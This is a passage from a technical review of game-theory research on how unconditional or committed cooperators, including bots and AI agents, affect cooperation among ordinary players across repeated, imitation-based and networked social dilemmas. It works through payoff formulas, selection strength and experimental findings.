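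When defectors arrive, ordinary players who had drifted into AllC have a reason to abandon it, because an AllC player loses 5 on average to each defector and a reciprocator loses only 1. Their switching can restore reciprocity if enough reciprocators remain. The added unconditional cooperators never switch, so defectors can keep exploiting them.

Researchers have proposed several ways to prevent or survive this drift.

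Errors can help or hurt, depending on the strategy. Pal and colleagues study a donation game that continues indefinitely, in which players occasionally make the wrong move. Two tit-for-tat players fall into long runs of retaliation and earn only half of what steady cooperation would give them, while AllC earns the full amount against both tit-for-tat and itself. Errors therefore give players an incentive to leave tit-for-tat, which they would otherwise abandon only through neutral drift.

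Errors have the opposite effect on win-stay, lose-shift. A player using this strategy repeats the last move if the partner cooperated and changes it if the partner defected. After accidentally defecting against an AllC partner, the player sees the partner cooperate and keeps defecting until another error occurs. Using Pal and colleagues' payoffs with b = 3 and c = 1, win-stay, lose-shift earns 2.5 a round against AllC and 2 against itself. AllC earns only 0.5 against win-stay, lose-shift, so it cannot spread by drift.

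Adding unconditional cooperators (AllC) lowers cooperation among players who use win-stay, lose-shift. These players almost always cooperate with each other but cooperate only half the time with an AllC partner, so their cooperation rate is about 1 − z/2, where z is the chance of meeting an AllC player. When z rises from 0 to 0.4, their rate falls from nearly 100% to about 80%, even though none of them has changed strategy.

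**Generosity** repairs the damage that errors do to tit-for-tat. A generous tit-for-tat player forgives a defection with some probability g, which ends the runs of retaliation. Forgiveness has to stay rare enough that constant defection does not pay. In a very long game, this requires

g ≤ (1 − c/b − z)/(1 − z).

With b = 3 and c = 1, reciprocators can forgive up to 67% of defections when there are no unconditional cooperators, 58% when z = 0.2, and 33% when z = 0.5. Reciprocators must therefore forgive less as unconditional cooperators become more common. Staying within these limits deters partners who defect indiscriminately, but a partner who tests first and then exploits only the unconditional cooperators is harder to deter.

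**The option to leave** has a mixed effect. In Khodarinova and Webb's model, players can end a partnership and live alone, which earns them a fixed amount per round. Conditional cooperators leave after one defection. Suppose players have the payoffs of the high-greed game (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), earn 2.5 a round living alone, and survive each round with probability 0.9. A conditional cooperator who leaves a defector then earns 2.5 a round, while defectors who stay together earn 1. Conditional cooperators can therefore spread among defectors from any starting share, so the tipping point disappears.

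But the defector they leave behind also gets 2.5 instead of 1, which makes exploitation less risky. Under the model's stability condition, a mixture of conditional and unconditional cooperators can keep out defectors only if no more than 11% are unconditional. Without the option to leave, the limit would be 44% for the same payoffs and d = 0.9. When the survival probability is 0.75 instead, the population settles at 87.5% conditional cooperators and 12.5% defectors. Introducing unconditional cooperators does not disrupt this mixture, because the remaining defectors reduce the payoff from cooperating unconditionally.

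Pal and colleagues instead model a population that consists of AllC players in normal times. When the number of defectors passes a threshold, some offspring of AllC players adopt a rescue strategy, and AllC can return once the defectors have gone. AllC is most common at one particular rate of producing rescuers. Added unconditional cooperators can't change strategy when defectors spread, so the ordinary players would have to supply all the rescuers.

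Committed players can also undermine cooperation that relies on reputation instead of long partnerships. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2017) study players who change partners and see a few of each new partner's past actions. A small fraction of committed players destabilizes the mechanisms previously proposed to sustain cooperation in this setting. Heller and Mohlin find another combination of strategies that does sustain it, so committed players undermine particular rules for judging a partner's record rather than reputation in general.

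### Committed minorities when players imitate

The calculations so far show which strategy earns more. If players imitate each other, the outcome also depends on selection strength, which is how much earnings affect copying. *Impact of Committed Minorities* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports that adding committed players to populations playing the iterated prisoner's dilemma produced tipping points, both in well-mixed populations and on networks. By contrast, Cardillo and Masuda had seen little effect in the one-shot game in a well-mixed population, even when unconditional cooperators replaced half the players.

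Whether a committed minority could lead the rest to full cooperation depended on its strategy and on the strength of selection. Unconditional cooperators could do so when selection was weak, and conditional cooperators could when it was strong. The conditional cooperators used tit-for-tat or extortion, a strategy that makes it worthwhile for the partner to cooperate while keeping more than half of the gains.

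The payoff calculations may explain this. When selection is strong, the outcome depends on how much defectors earn, and committed reciprocators keep those earnings low and can make up the critical share themselves. When selection is weak, players copy each other almost at random, so the extra earnings that defectors get from unconditional cooperators matter little. If nobody experiments with new behaviour, random drift can take a finite population out of universal defection, because the committed players still provide an example of cooperation to copy, but it cannot take the population out of universal cooperation, because no defectors remain to copy.

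He and colleagues report the same pattern across different networks and imitation rules. They also found that too many committed conditional cooperators could hinder cooperation in structured populations, so the effect can still reverse when conditional cooperators replace unconditional ones.

### Games with a known last round

All of this assumes that players never know which round is the last. If they do know, a self-interested player will defect in that round, since the partner can't respond afterward. A self-interested player also has no reason to cooperate in the round before, because a self-interested partner will defect in the last round regardless. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

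Self-interested players still defect in every round when unconditional cooperators are added, whether the chance of meeting one, z, is 1% or 99%. Whatever happens now, unconditional cooperators will cooperate in the next round and self-interested players will defect, so neither kind of partner rewards cooperation.

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) proved that a small chance of meeting a reciprocator can sustain cooperation in a finitely repeated game. Suppose Bob is self-interested, but Ann believes there is a small probability δ that he can only play tit-for-tat. If he fails to return her cooperation, she learns that he is self-interested, and both defect until the end. If he behaves like a tit-for-tat player, she remains unsure and has a reason to keep cooperating. With many rounds to go, keeping her unsure is worth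 more to Bob than one successful defection.

Kreps and colleagues set R = 1 and P = 0 and show that Bob imitates tit-for-tat with certainty as long as more than

(2T − 4S + 2δ)/δ

rounds remain. They also show that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game. Making the game longer therefore adds rounds of cooperation and leaves the period of defection bounded. With T = 1.5, S = −0.5 and δ = 10%, the formula gives 52 rounds. This is a cautious guarantee, and Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose. Cooperation can begin in much shorter games.

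Even if Ann knows that Bob is self-interested, he still has a reason to act like a tit-for-tat player as long as he is not sure that she knows, and she has a reason to play along.

Kreps and colleagues also consider the possibility that a player enjoys mutual cooperation. In a single round, such a player would cooperate if they expected the other to do the same. In the repeated game, cooperation can then last until the final few rounds, but only if each player thinks the other might be this type, and there are also equilibria without lasting cooperation. The possibility of a tit-for-tat partner gives a stronger guarantee of cooperation.

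Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) point out in *Cooperation without Reputation* that this argument needs altruists who answer defection with defection. If cooperating is always best for the altruists, a self-interested player gains nothing by pretending to be one. In a two-round version of their game, with T = 1,000, R = 800, P = 350 and S = 0, cooperating in the first round costs a self-interested player 200. If the partner is a reciprocator, the player can then earn 1,000 instead of 350 by defecting in the second round. Cooperating first is therefore worthwhile if at least 200/650, or 31%, of partners reciprocate. Replacing self-interested players with unconditional cooperators doesn't change the share of reciprocators, but replacing reciprocators with them can push that share below 31%.

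### Experiments with a known last round

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory by changing the chance of meeting a programmed reciprocator. Every participant made 200 choices in one of four conditions, which Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, describe:

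- Partners played 20 games of ten rounds, with a new person in each game.
- Strangers played 200 single rounds with changing partners.
- In Computer50, participants played ten-round games with a 50% chance that the opponent was a tit-for-tat computer.
- In Computer0, the chance was 0.1%.

Cooperation was highest in Computer50 and lowest among Strangers. Partners and Computer0 fell in between and did not differ significantly from each other. By the end of the sessions, more than 60% of participants in each of the three repeated conditions cooperated in the first round, and cooperation stayed above 50% for at least six rounds before dropping below 10% in the last round.

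Andreoni and Miller read these results as strong support for Kreps and colleagues. The ordering fits, but the advantage of Computer50 has a simpler possible explanation. A tit-for-tat computer never defects first, so participants who responded in kind would also have cooperated for longer. If expecting a reciprocator were the main influence, cooperation should also have been higher in Computer50 in the first round, before anyone had seen the opponent move, but it was higher among Partners. No condition had computers that always cooperated, so the experiment cannot show whether reciprocation mattered or just having a more cooperative opponent.

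Andreoni and Miller found that cooperation among the Strangers persisted through all 200 single rounds. Self-interest does not explain this cooperation, which they attributed to altruistic people in the group.

Cooper and colleagues compared single and repeated encounters. Forty students at the University of Iowa played 20 one-shot games, matched so that no choice could influence how a later partner behaved. Another 30 played ten one-shot games and then two ten-round games, each with a fixed partner. The first group cooperated in 22% of choices in its last ten games. The second group cooperated in 52% of choices in its first repeated game and 57% in its second.

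Repetition clearly increased cooperation, but few people played as the theory of Kreps and colleagues predicts. Cooper and colleagues found only 3 pairs out of 30 in which nobody cooperated after a defection or in the last round. In the equilibrium they used for comparison, cooperation begins near 70% and falls below 10% by the fifth round. Actual cooperation stayed above 50% through the ninth round, and almost a quarter of players cooperated in the tenth and last, when a self-interested player has nothing to gain by cooperating.

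Natural unconditional cooperators were rare in Cooper and colleagues' one-shot games. The researchers classified five of the 40 players as altruists in the last ten games, and only one of the five cooperated every time. Most of the cooperation came from people who cooperated in some games but not others.

Later work suggests that many people follow a simpler plan than the one in the theory. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Embrey and colleagues pooled five earlier experiments with 340 participants and added one of their own. With experience, players learned to cooperate conditionally up to some round and defect from then on. After they had learned this, their first defection gradually came earlier. Cox and colleagues proposed that players follow a similar plan after a 2015 experiment in which first movers could see their partners' past play. Cooperation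 went up even though this prevented partners from building a false reputation.

Embrey and colleagues also explain why longer games produce more cooperation at the start. A longer game lowers the number of conditional cooperators a player must expect to meet for being one to be worthwhile. When they changed the length of the game but held this number constant, cooperation in the first round stayed about the same.

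The measure is closely related to the critical share of reciprocators, so it also gives a prediction about unconditional cooperators. In a donation game of H rounds, tit-for-tat matches constant defection when the share of reciprocators is

r = c[1 + (H − 1)z] / [(H − 1)(b − c)].

In a ten-round donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the share of reciprocators the population needs for them to earn as much as constant defectors rises from 5.6% at z = 0 to 15.6% at z = 0.2. Real populations may have more than enough. In an experiment by Mao and colleagues, summarized by Embrey and colleagues, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays, and about 40% of them kept cooperating until their partner defected, even though this cost them money. If 40% of ordinary players did the same in the donation game, they would earn more than constant defectors until unconditional cooperators made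 up about 38% of the population.

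## How many are needed when players copy one another?

In a single encounter, defecting earns more than cooperating, however many unconditional cooperators there are. Players who copy one another may cooperate anyway, because they sometimes copy someone who earned less. How many unconditional cooperators it takes to get the rest to cooperate depends mainly on selection strength. For very similar prisoner's dilemmas, the models below imply that the share needed ranges from about 5% of the population to more than 99%.

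### One round of copying

Masuda uses the Moran process, a standard model of birth and death in biology. As a model of imitation it works like this:

1. Every player plays the one-shot game with every other player and averages the payoffs.
2. A player's fitness is 1 − w + w × average payoff. The selection strength w runs from 0, where everyone has the same fitness, to 1, where fitness equals payoff.
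3. Chance picks one player to update. If it picks an unconditional cooperator, nothing changes.
4. An ordinary player takes over the behaviour of a role model. Anyone can be the role model, including an unconditional cooperator, and someone with twice the fitness has twice the chance.

In Masuda's game R = 1, S = P = 0 and T is above 1. Players earn something only from partners who cooperate, so at w = 1 a defector's fitness is always T times a cooperator's. Suppose T = 1.5 and there are 10 unconditional cooperators for every 100 ordinary players, 20 of whom cooperate. If a cooperator's fitness is counted as 1, the 30 cooperators have a total fitness of 30 and the 80 defectors have a total of 80 × 1.5 = 120. Updating players copy others in proportion to fitness, so they copy a cooperator 30 times in 150, or 20% of the time, and cooperation among ordinary players stays at 20%. Without the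 10 unconditional cooperators the chance would be 20 in 140, or 14%, and cooperation would eventually fall to zero.

More generally, let K be how many times likelier a player is to copy any one defector than any one cooperator. With y unconditional cooperators per ordinary player, cooperation rises as long as x + y is larger than Kx. It therefore settles at

x = y/(K − 1),

and all ordinary players cooperate once y reaches K − 1. As a cooperator share, that is z = 1 − 1/K. When nearly everyone cooperates, K in Masuda's game is 1 + w(T − 1), which gives his condition for full cooperation:

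T ≤ 1 + y/w.

The table shows where cooperation among ordinary players settles when T = 1.5.

| Unconditional cooperators per 100 ordinary players | Cooperator share (z) | x at w = 0.1 | x at w = 1/3 | x at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 62% | 30% | 4% |
| 5 | 5% | 100% | 49% | 10% |
| 10 | 9% | 100% | 73% | 20% |
| 20 | 17% | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| 50 | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cooperation rises steadily in every column as the number of unconditional cooperators grows. At w = 1, each unconditional cooperator sustains cooperation in two ordinary players, until everybody cooperates. Masuda's imperfect zealots, who returned to cooperation with probability 0.9 when they updated, sustained almost as much cooperation as perfect ones.

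His choice of S = P = 0 removes fear from the game, but this matters little for the last step to full cooperation, because by then cooperators hardly ever meet a defector. For other payoffs the condition becomes y ≥ w(T − R)/(1 − w + wR), as long as cooperation doesn't get stuck at a lower level. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, full cooperation at w = 0.1 requires 9 unconditional cooperators per 100 ordinary players.

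### Traffic in one direction

Copying alone would not sustain cooperation. When an ordinary cooperator and a defector could each copy the other, the defector's higher payoff makes the switch to defection more likely. Unconditional cooperators never copy defectors, but defectors can copy them. This remains possible even if every ordinary player defects, so the outcome in Masuda's model does not depend on how many players cooperated at the start.

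Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, model players who don't copy one another. Some are committed to cooperation, and the rest move towards whichever action currently earns more. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the rest defect, whatever the committed share. Ye, Zino and Cao (2026), in *Awareness in collective decision-making*, point out that players who choose whatever earns them most given what others do also don't contribute in a standard public goods game, where each player decides whether to pay into a shared pool. Learning that others contribute gives them no reason to do so too.

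### Why a later model found almost no effect

Cardillo and Masuda kept the one-way traffic and still found that unconditional cooperators barely changed behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma. In their main model, a player compares payoffs with one randomly chosen other and adopts that person's behaviour with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff))).

Under this rule, K is exp(β × the defector's payoff advantage), where β is the selection strength and has no upper limit. K therefore grows exponentially with β.

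One of their examples has T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5, which is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 and every payoff halved. A defector's advantage is then always 0.5. The next table compares this game with Masuda's at T = 1.5. Its fourth column gives the chance that a player copies the defector when the only possible role models are one defector and one cooperator.

| Rule | Selection strength | K near full cooperation | Chance of copying the defector | Cooperator share needed for full cooperation |
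|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moran process | w = 0.1 | 1.05 | 51% | 5% |
| Moran process | w = 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 33% |
| Pairwise comparison | β = 1 | 1.65 | 62% | 39% |
| Pairwise comparison | β = 10 | 148 | 99% | 99% |

At β = 10, making half the population unconditional cooperators raises cooperation among the others to only 0.7%. By this measure, the strongest selection Masuda considered is slightly weaker than the weakest in Cardillo and Masuda's study. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because "strong selection" means something different in each.

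Cardillo and Masuda attribute part of the contrast to the update rule. When they switched to the infinite-population version of the Moran process, 0.3 unconditional cooperators per ordinary player, or 23% of the population, were enough for full cooperation in all their games at every selection strength they tried. But Masuda had already tried pairwise comparison at a strength of 0.5 and got much the same results as with the Moran process, so pairwise comparison is not an obstacle in itself. The update rule matters because the Moran process limits K. In Masuda's game K can never exceed T. In games with negative payoffs, the modeller first has to add a constant to every payoff, since fitness cannot be negative. The constant makes the differences between players relatively smaller, which weakens selection further.

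### The critical mass in the stag hunt

Cardillo and Masuda did find a critical mass in another game, the stag hunt. It takes two hunters to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone, so each hunter's best reply is to do what the other does. In the usual notation, R is larger than T and P is larger than S, so there is fear but no greed. A conditional cooperator in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is in effect playing a stag hunt, because they value mutual cooperation more than the temptation payoff.

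With T = 0.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5, cooperating earns more than defecting once the chance of meeting a cooperator passes 50%. Players who always chose the better-paid action would therefore start cooperating only when unconditional cooperators made up half the population. Players who copy one another start earlier. In Cardillo and Masuda's equations, the critical mass of unconditional cooperators is about 29% at β = 10 and about 7% at β = 1. They report no critical mass at β = 100, but the same equations give about 45% there, just below the 50% needed when players always choose the better-paid action. In simulations at β = 10 with 10,000 players, each meeting about ten random partners per round, cooperation jumped from almost none to full when unconditional cooperators made up about 15% of the population.

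Weak selection lowers the critical mass because it allows more ordinary players to copy the unconditional cooperators while cooperating still earns less than defecting. These early imitators raise the chance of meeting a cooperator until cooperating earns more. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating never earns more, so each imitator remains a little worse off than a defector.

The stag hunt can have a critical mass even when players do not copy one another. In Huang and colleagues' equations, players who respond only to payoffs all move to cooperation once the committed share passes a tipping point. Below it, random fluctuations can still carry the population across, and the expected wait shrinks exponentially as the committed share grows. They also simulated hunters on a grid who predict one another's targets and plan accordingly. When a stag required two hunters, adding players committed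 to the stag lowered the group's earnings, since the others could easily coordinate without them. When it required five or six, each added committed player raised earnings. When it required seven or more, a few committed players made no difference, and only a larger number raised earnings. These results measure the whole group's earnings, so they do not directly show how often the uncommitted players joined a stag hunt.

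### Networks with hubs

Some networks have hubs, players with far more neighbours than most. On these, Cardillo and Masuda found a critical mass even in the prisoner's dilemma and under strong selection. They simulated 1,000 players with six neighbours on average, placed the unconditional cooperators at random and started everyone else as a defector. At β = 10, cooperation among ordinary players rose markedly once unconditional cooperators exceeded 25%. (For this example the paper prints S = 0.5, which would not be a prisoner's dilemma, but a sweep through many payoffs gives the same 25% for games that are.)

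This result depends on players adding up their payoffs from all their neighbours. A cooperating hub can then earn a higher total than a defector with three neighbours, even while earning less per encounter, so the hub's neighbours copy it. When Cardillo and Masuda divided each player's total by the player's number of neighbours, the shape of the network made little difference.

Booker and colleagues also added up payoffs on networks with hubs, but saw less benefit. At β = 5, their unconditional cooperators only slightly reduced defection, even at 40% of the population. This may be because they used b = 2 and c = 1, which makes the gain from defecting against a cooperator equal to the reward for mutual cooperation. In Cardillo and Masuda's example, the gain is half the reward. Players in Booker and colleagues' networks also had fewer neighbours, four on average.

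Both studies scattered the unconditional cooperators at random. Ye and colleagues show how much placement can matter in a coordination game, where players gain only by matching their neighbours. They simulated best repliers on a network of 84 people reconstructed from real interactions, with 16 of them committed to the new behaviour. Everyone else joined the 16 when they held the most central positions, but only a few did when they held the least central ones. Ye and colleagues also find that a smaller committed minority is enough if people sometimes adopt whichever behaviour is gaining popularity.

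### How long full cooperation takes

In a finite population where players never experiment, even one unconditional cooperator eventually leads to full cooperation, because defectors can always copy the cooperator by chance, but once everyone cooperates there is no defector left to copy. *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots* (Nakajima and Masuda, 2015) therefore calculates how long this takes.

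Nakajima and Masuda used the Moran process and found the same threshold as in the infinite population. If T is below 1 + y/w, the wait, measured in updates per player, grows only with the logarithm of the population size. Going from 100 to 200 ordinary players makes it about 15% longer. If T is above the threshold, the wait grows exponentially. For T = 1.5, w = 1 and 10 unconditional cooperators per 100 ordinary players, their formula implies that going from 100 to 200 ordinary players makes the wait almost 50 million times longer. In practice, a large population would stay near the 20% cooperation in the first table, although a group the size of a school class might rise above it.

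With unconditional cooperators added, a population reaches full cooperation quickly if selection is weak enough, however unfavourable the payoffs. Without them, weakening selection does not turn exponentially slow change into fast change.

Coordination games again have a critical mass. In an example from Nakajima and Masuda, 200 ordinary players and 40 unconditional cooperators earn 1 for matching their partner and nothing otherwise. At selection strength w = 1, cooperation among the ordinary players quickly reaches about 10%. Most of the time until everyone cooperates then passes before chance lifts cooperation above about 20%, after which it soon spreads to everyone. Once unconditional cooperators make up about 17% of the population, this delay disappears at every selection strength.

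### Helping everyone or only cooperators

An unconditional cooperator sets an example but also rewards defectors. Booker and colleagues compared such agents with discriminating ones, which cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. They assumed that discriminating agents know in advance what each person will do. Defectors see these agents only defect, so they cannot learn cooperation by copying them, and the agents influence people only through payoffs. In a large population playing the donation game, cooperation earns more than defection once the share of discriminating agents exceeds c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, that threshold is one third, at any selection strength.

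The next table applies Booker and colleagues' formulas to 100 people playing this game. It gives the number of agents needed for the population to spend more time in full cooperation than in full defection, assuming people very rarely try something new on their own.

| Selection strength (β) | Agents who help everyone | Agents who help only cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 52 |
| 1 | 59 | 52 |
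| 5 | about 5,500 | 52 |

Under weak selection, when payoffs have little influence on whom players copy, a handful of unconditional cooperators increases cooperation more than dozens of agents that reward cooperation. Under strong selection, players follow payoffs closely, and adding unconditional cooperators becomes a very inefficient way to increase cooperation.

The middle row probably overstates the effect of the agents who help everyone. The method assumes that the population always reaches full cooperation or full defection before anyone experiments. By the reasoning of Nakajima and Masuda, 100 people with 59 such agents at β = 1 would instead stay around 34% cooperation for an extremely long time. The problem is smaller for the 3 agents in the first row because, when selection is weak, chance can bring 100 people to full cooperation fairly soon.

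*Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of this work, adds a case in which people can tell humans and AI agents apart. Cooperation is higher when people ignore how well the AI agents do. The equations in Booker and colleagues' version show how large this effect can be. A defector who ignores the agents' payoffs copies an unconditional cooperator half the time. In a large population with c = 1, the cooperator share needed for everyone to cooperate then falls from 63% to 48% at β = 1, and from 99% to 66% at β = 5.

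*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern in the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a split and both players get nothing if the receiver rejects it. The model has 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers, alongside AI agents that are either generous proposers, who always offer half, or strict receivers, who reject anything less. Under weak selection, one agent of either kind makes all the human proposers fair. Under strong selection (β = 100), generous proposers have no effect on their own, but about 58 strict receivers make both human groups fair. A generous proposer treats fair and greedy receivers alike, much as an unconditional cooperator treats cooperators and defectors alike, whereas a strict receiver leaves greedy proposers with nothing.

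### When players can decline to play

People can often avoid an encounter. *Small Bots, Big Impact* (Sharma, Guo and colleagues, 2023) adds a third action to the prisoner's dilemma, sitting out, which gives both players a small guaranteed payoff. Without bots, everyone in a well-mixed population ends up sitting out, because defectors do better than cooperators, and once defectors are common, sitting out does better than meeting them.

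Bots that always cooperate give players who are sitting out a reason to return. Suppose sitting out is worth 0.3, mutual cooperation 1 and defecting against a cooperator 1.2, and there are 20 bots per 100 ordinary players, all of whom sit out. The first ordinary player to return would average 0.42 by cooperating and 0.45 by defecting. Both are better than 0.3, but defecting is more profitable than cooperating.

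Whether the returning players cooperate then depends on selection strength, meaning how strongly payoffs influence imitation. Sharma and colleagues found that cooperation takes over when selection is weak. When it is strong, the bots still end the boycott, but defection takes over. Bots that always defected or always sat out made no difference in well-mixed populations, because they don't make cooperation any more attractive than sitting out.

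### How closely do people follow payoffs?

All these numbers depend on the strength of selection, which researchers have rarely measured in people. Masuda relies on an experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, in which participants in a prisoner's dilemma failed to imitate the most successful player about 30% of the time. He takes this as a sign that selection among humans is relatively weak, but adds that the experiment is also evidence against extremely weak selection.

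A 30% failure rate is still far below what his most favourable case requires. At w = 0.1 and T = 1.5, a player choosing between one defector and one cooperator copies the better-paid defector only 51% of the time, and only 60% at w = 1. If people copy the higher earner 70% of the time, K is about 2.3. Full cooperation would then require a cooperator share of about 57%, and a 9% share would produce only 7% or 8% cooperation among everyone else.

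This conversion is rough because the experiment did not offer people a simple choice between one defector and one cooperator. Some of those who did not imitate the best player may also have kept their old behaviour instead of copying someone worse, in which case K and the required share would both be higher. The estimate also applies only to the stakes in that experiment. Under pairwise comparison, doubling every payoff squares K, which would raise the required share from 57% to about 82%.

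## When do more cooperators lower cooperation among imitators?

In the well-mixed models of imitation, adding unconditional cooperators to a prisoner's dilemma raised cooperation among ordinary players or left it almost unchanged. But it can fall in two main cases. On a grid, where players meet only their neighbours, scattered unconditional cooperators can stop ordinary cooperators from forming the clusters they depend on. In the snowdrift game, where cooperating is the better choice when few others cooperate, ordinary players can defect and benefit from the added players' cooperation.

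### How unconditional cooperators enrich defectors on a grid

If the temptation to defect is modest, players on a grid can sustain cooperation without unconditional cooperators. Ordinary cooperators survive by forming clusters, where most of their neighbours also cooperate, while a defector outside the cluster can exploit only the few cooperators next to it.

Suppose everyone plays with eight neighbours and adds up the payoffs, with R = 1, P = 0, T = 1.1 and S = −0.1. A straight line separates a large cluster of cooperators from a field of defectors.

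- A cooperator on the edge has five cooperating neighbours and three defecting ones, and earns 5 × 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 4.7.
- The defector facing it has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3 × 1.1 = 3.3.

If players copy higher earners, the defector becomes a cooperator and the cluster grows. With two unconditional cooperators added in the row behind it, the defector has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5.5. The edge cooperator is too far from the added players to benefit and still earns 4.7, so it copies the defector and the cluster shrinks.

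An unconditional cooperator changes the comparison between the defector's earnings and the edge cooperator's only if it is in one of the three places behind the defector. One beside the defector is also next to the edge cooperator, so it raises both their earnings by 1.1. One inside the cluster adds nothing, because the edge cooperator's neighbours there already cooperate. Unconditional cooperators must fill at least two of the three places behind the defector. If they are scattered at random, the chance of this is about 3% when they make up a tenth of the population, 10% when they make up a fifth, and 35% when they make up two fifths.

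Isolated unconditional cooperators don't make up for this by getting others to copy them. When selection is strong, almost nobody copies an unconditional cooperator surrounded by defectors, because it earns −0.8 while each of those defectors earns at least 1.1.

### Where simulations find a fall

Si and colleagues simulated 100,000 players on a grid, each with eight neighbours, and replaced up to half of the players with bots. They set R = 1 and P = 0, and set greed and fear to the same value r, the dilemma strength (0.1 in the example above). Below r ≈ 0.13, clustering alone sustained cooperation, and adding bots reduced it. Above 0.13, where all ordinary players would end up defecting without bots, adding bots raised cooperation slightly, but fewer than 10% of ordinary players cooperated even when half the population were bots. In a well-mixed population of 500, by contrast, bots raised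 cooperation at the same selection strength.

These results are for players who either cooperate or defect. By default, a tenth of the bots in this set-up always defected, so the cooperative bots might not have caused all of the drop in cooperation. Zhang found that cooperation also dropped with no added defectors, which removes most of this doubt.

Zhang's grid has 10,000 players with four neighbours each, who usually copy their richest neighbour if that neighbour earned more than they did. The payoffs are R = 1 and P = S = 0, while T varies. Stubborn cooperators lowered cooperation only slightly when T was below 1.25, but significantly from about 1.3 upwards. Cooperation among the others fell steadily as the number of stubborn cooperators rose, and few were needed. With 500, or 5% of the population, only a few tiny clusters of cooperators survived.

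In the simulations, cooperation first collapses, because players start at random positions and defectors exploit the cooperators who have no cluster to protect them. The remaining clusters then expand. At T = 1.3, stubborn cooperators made no difference to the collapse but held back the expansion. Each was surrounded by defectors who exploited it, and together they formed a barrier that clusters could not cross. Stubborn defectors are weaker obstacles because nobody can profit from exploiting them. At T = 1.3, they changed the final level of cooperation only when stubborn cooperators were also present.

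*Spatial prisoner's dilemma games with zealous cooperators*, by Matsuzawa, Tanimoto and Fukuda (2016), had earlier studied the case without stubborn defectors. According to Zhang, it found that whether unconditional cooperators raise or lower cooperation depends on how well the network supports cooperation without them. That agrees with Si and colleagues' results, in which the effect changes direction near r = 0.13. Unconditional cooperators do harm by disrupting clusters, so they do little harm where there are few clusters.

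Cooperation may not keep falling as the share of unconditional cooperators grows. In *Zealous cooperation does not always promote cooperation in public goods games*, Wang and Sun placed unconditional cooperators in a spatial game where groups of neighbours contribute to shared pools. A moderate proportion of them reduced cooperation, and only a large proportion increased it. Si and colleagues tested shares up to one half and describe no such recovery at weak dilemma strengths. Wang and Sun refer to the level of cooperation "in the system", which may include the unconditional cooperators themselves. If it does, cooperation among ordinary players fell by more than reported, and the later rise could come partly or wholly from counting the added cooperators.

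Wang and Sun also tested the explanation directly by making the unconditional cooperators less productive. Neighbouring defectors then gained less from them, and cooperation could spread. This is good evidence that unconditional cooperators lower cooperation by raising the payoffs of nearby defectors, not merely by blocking its spread.

Even cooperators who can switch to defection can have a similar effect. In *Effect of initial fraction of cooperators on cooperative behavior*, Shigaki, Wang and colleagues (2013) found that final cooperation on a grid could be higher when the initial share of cooperators was relatively low. All their players could change strategy, so exploited cooperators could become defectors and leave fewer cooperators to exploit, whereas defectors can exploit unconditional cooperators indefinitely.

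### Separating payoffs from example

Grid simulations do not separate the effect of fixed agents on payoffs from the effect of ordinary players copying them. The main model in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) provides a way to look at payoffs alone. Fixed agents occupy random places on a network, and ordinary players copy only one another. Selection is very weak, so over a long time the population moves back and forth between cooperation and defection, and the paper calculates average cooperation among ordinary players.

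The analysis focuses on neutral agents, which give nothing to anybody, and tit-for-tat-like agents, which cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. Each kind helps cooperation most at an intermediate share of the network, around 40% to 50% in the main example, a donation game with four neighbours and b/c = 3.5. Too few agents give cooperators little protection from defectors, and too many keep cooperators from clustering. According to the formulas, cooperation in this game becomes more common than defection once neutral agents make up 17% of the network, or tit-for-tat-like agents 5%.

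The general formula also covers unconditional cooperators, who give b to everyone and receive help only from cooperators. In the donation game it then simplifies to

average cooperation = 1/2 + A(b − nc),

where n is the number of neighbours and A is a positive number that shrinks as the share of unconditional cooperators grows. They therefore never change which behaviour is more common. They only pull cooperation towards one half, from above if b/c is larger than n and from below if it is smaller. The table uses the network of 800 places and the selection strength from Fu and colleagues' example.

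| Share of unconditional cooperators | Cooperation, b/c = 5 | Cooperation, b/c = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 42% |
| 20% | 57% | 44% |
| 50% | 54% | 47% |

Neutral agents work better because a cooperator loses nothing when it meets one. Unconditional cooperators lack this advantage because a cooperating neighbour loses c when it meets one, while a defecting neighbour loses nothing.

As in Si and colleagues' simulations, cooperation falls where the network supports it and rises slightly where it does not. The boundary is also similar. With eight neighbours, the condition b/c > 8 corresponds to r below 1/7, or about 0.143, and in their simulations the change occurs at about 0.13. The agreement may be partly coincidence, because the imitation rule and selection strength differ.

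### What noise does to clusters

On a grid, as in a well-mixed population, weak selection makes players more willing to copy someone who earns less. At the selection strength Si and colleagues used for their main results, a defector earning 1.1 copies an isolated unconditional cooperator earning −0.8 in about six of every billion comparisons. If selection is a hundred times weaker, it does so 45% of the time. Accordingly, Si and colleagues found that when selection was weak, bots raised cooperation on the grid and made the outcome vary less from run to run. Wang and Sun likewise found that the harm grew as players became less random.

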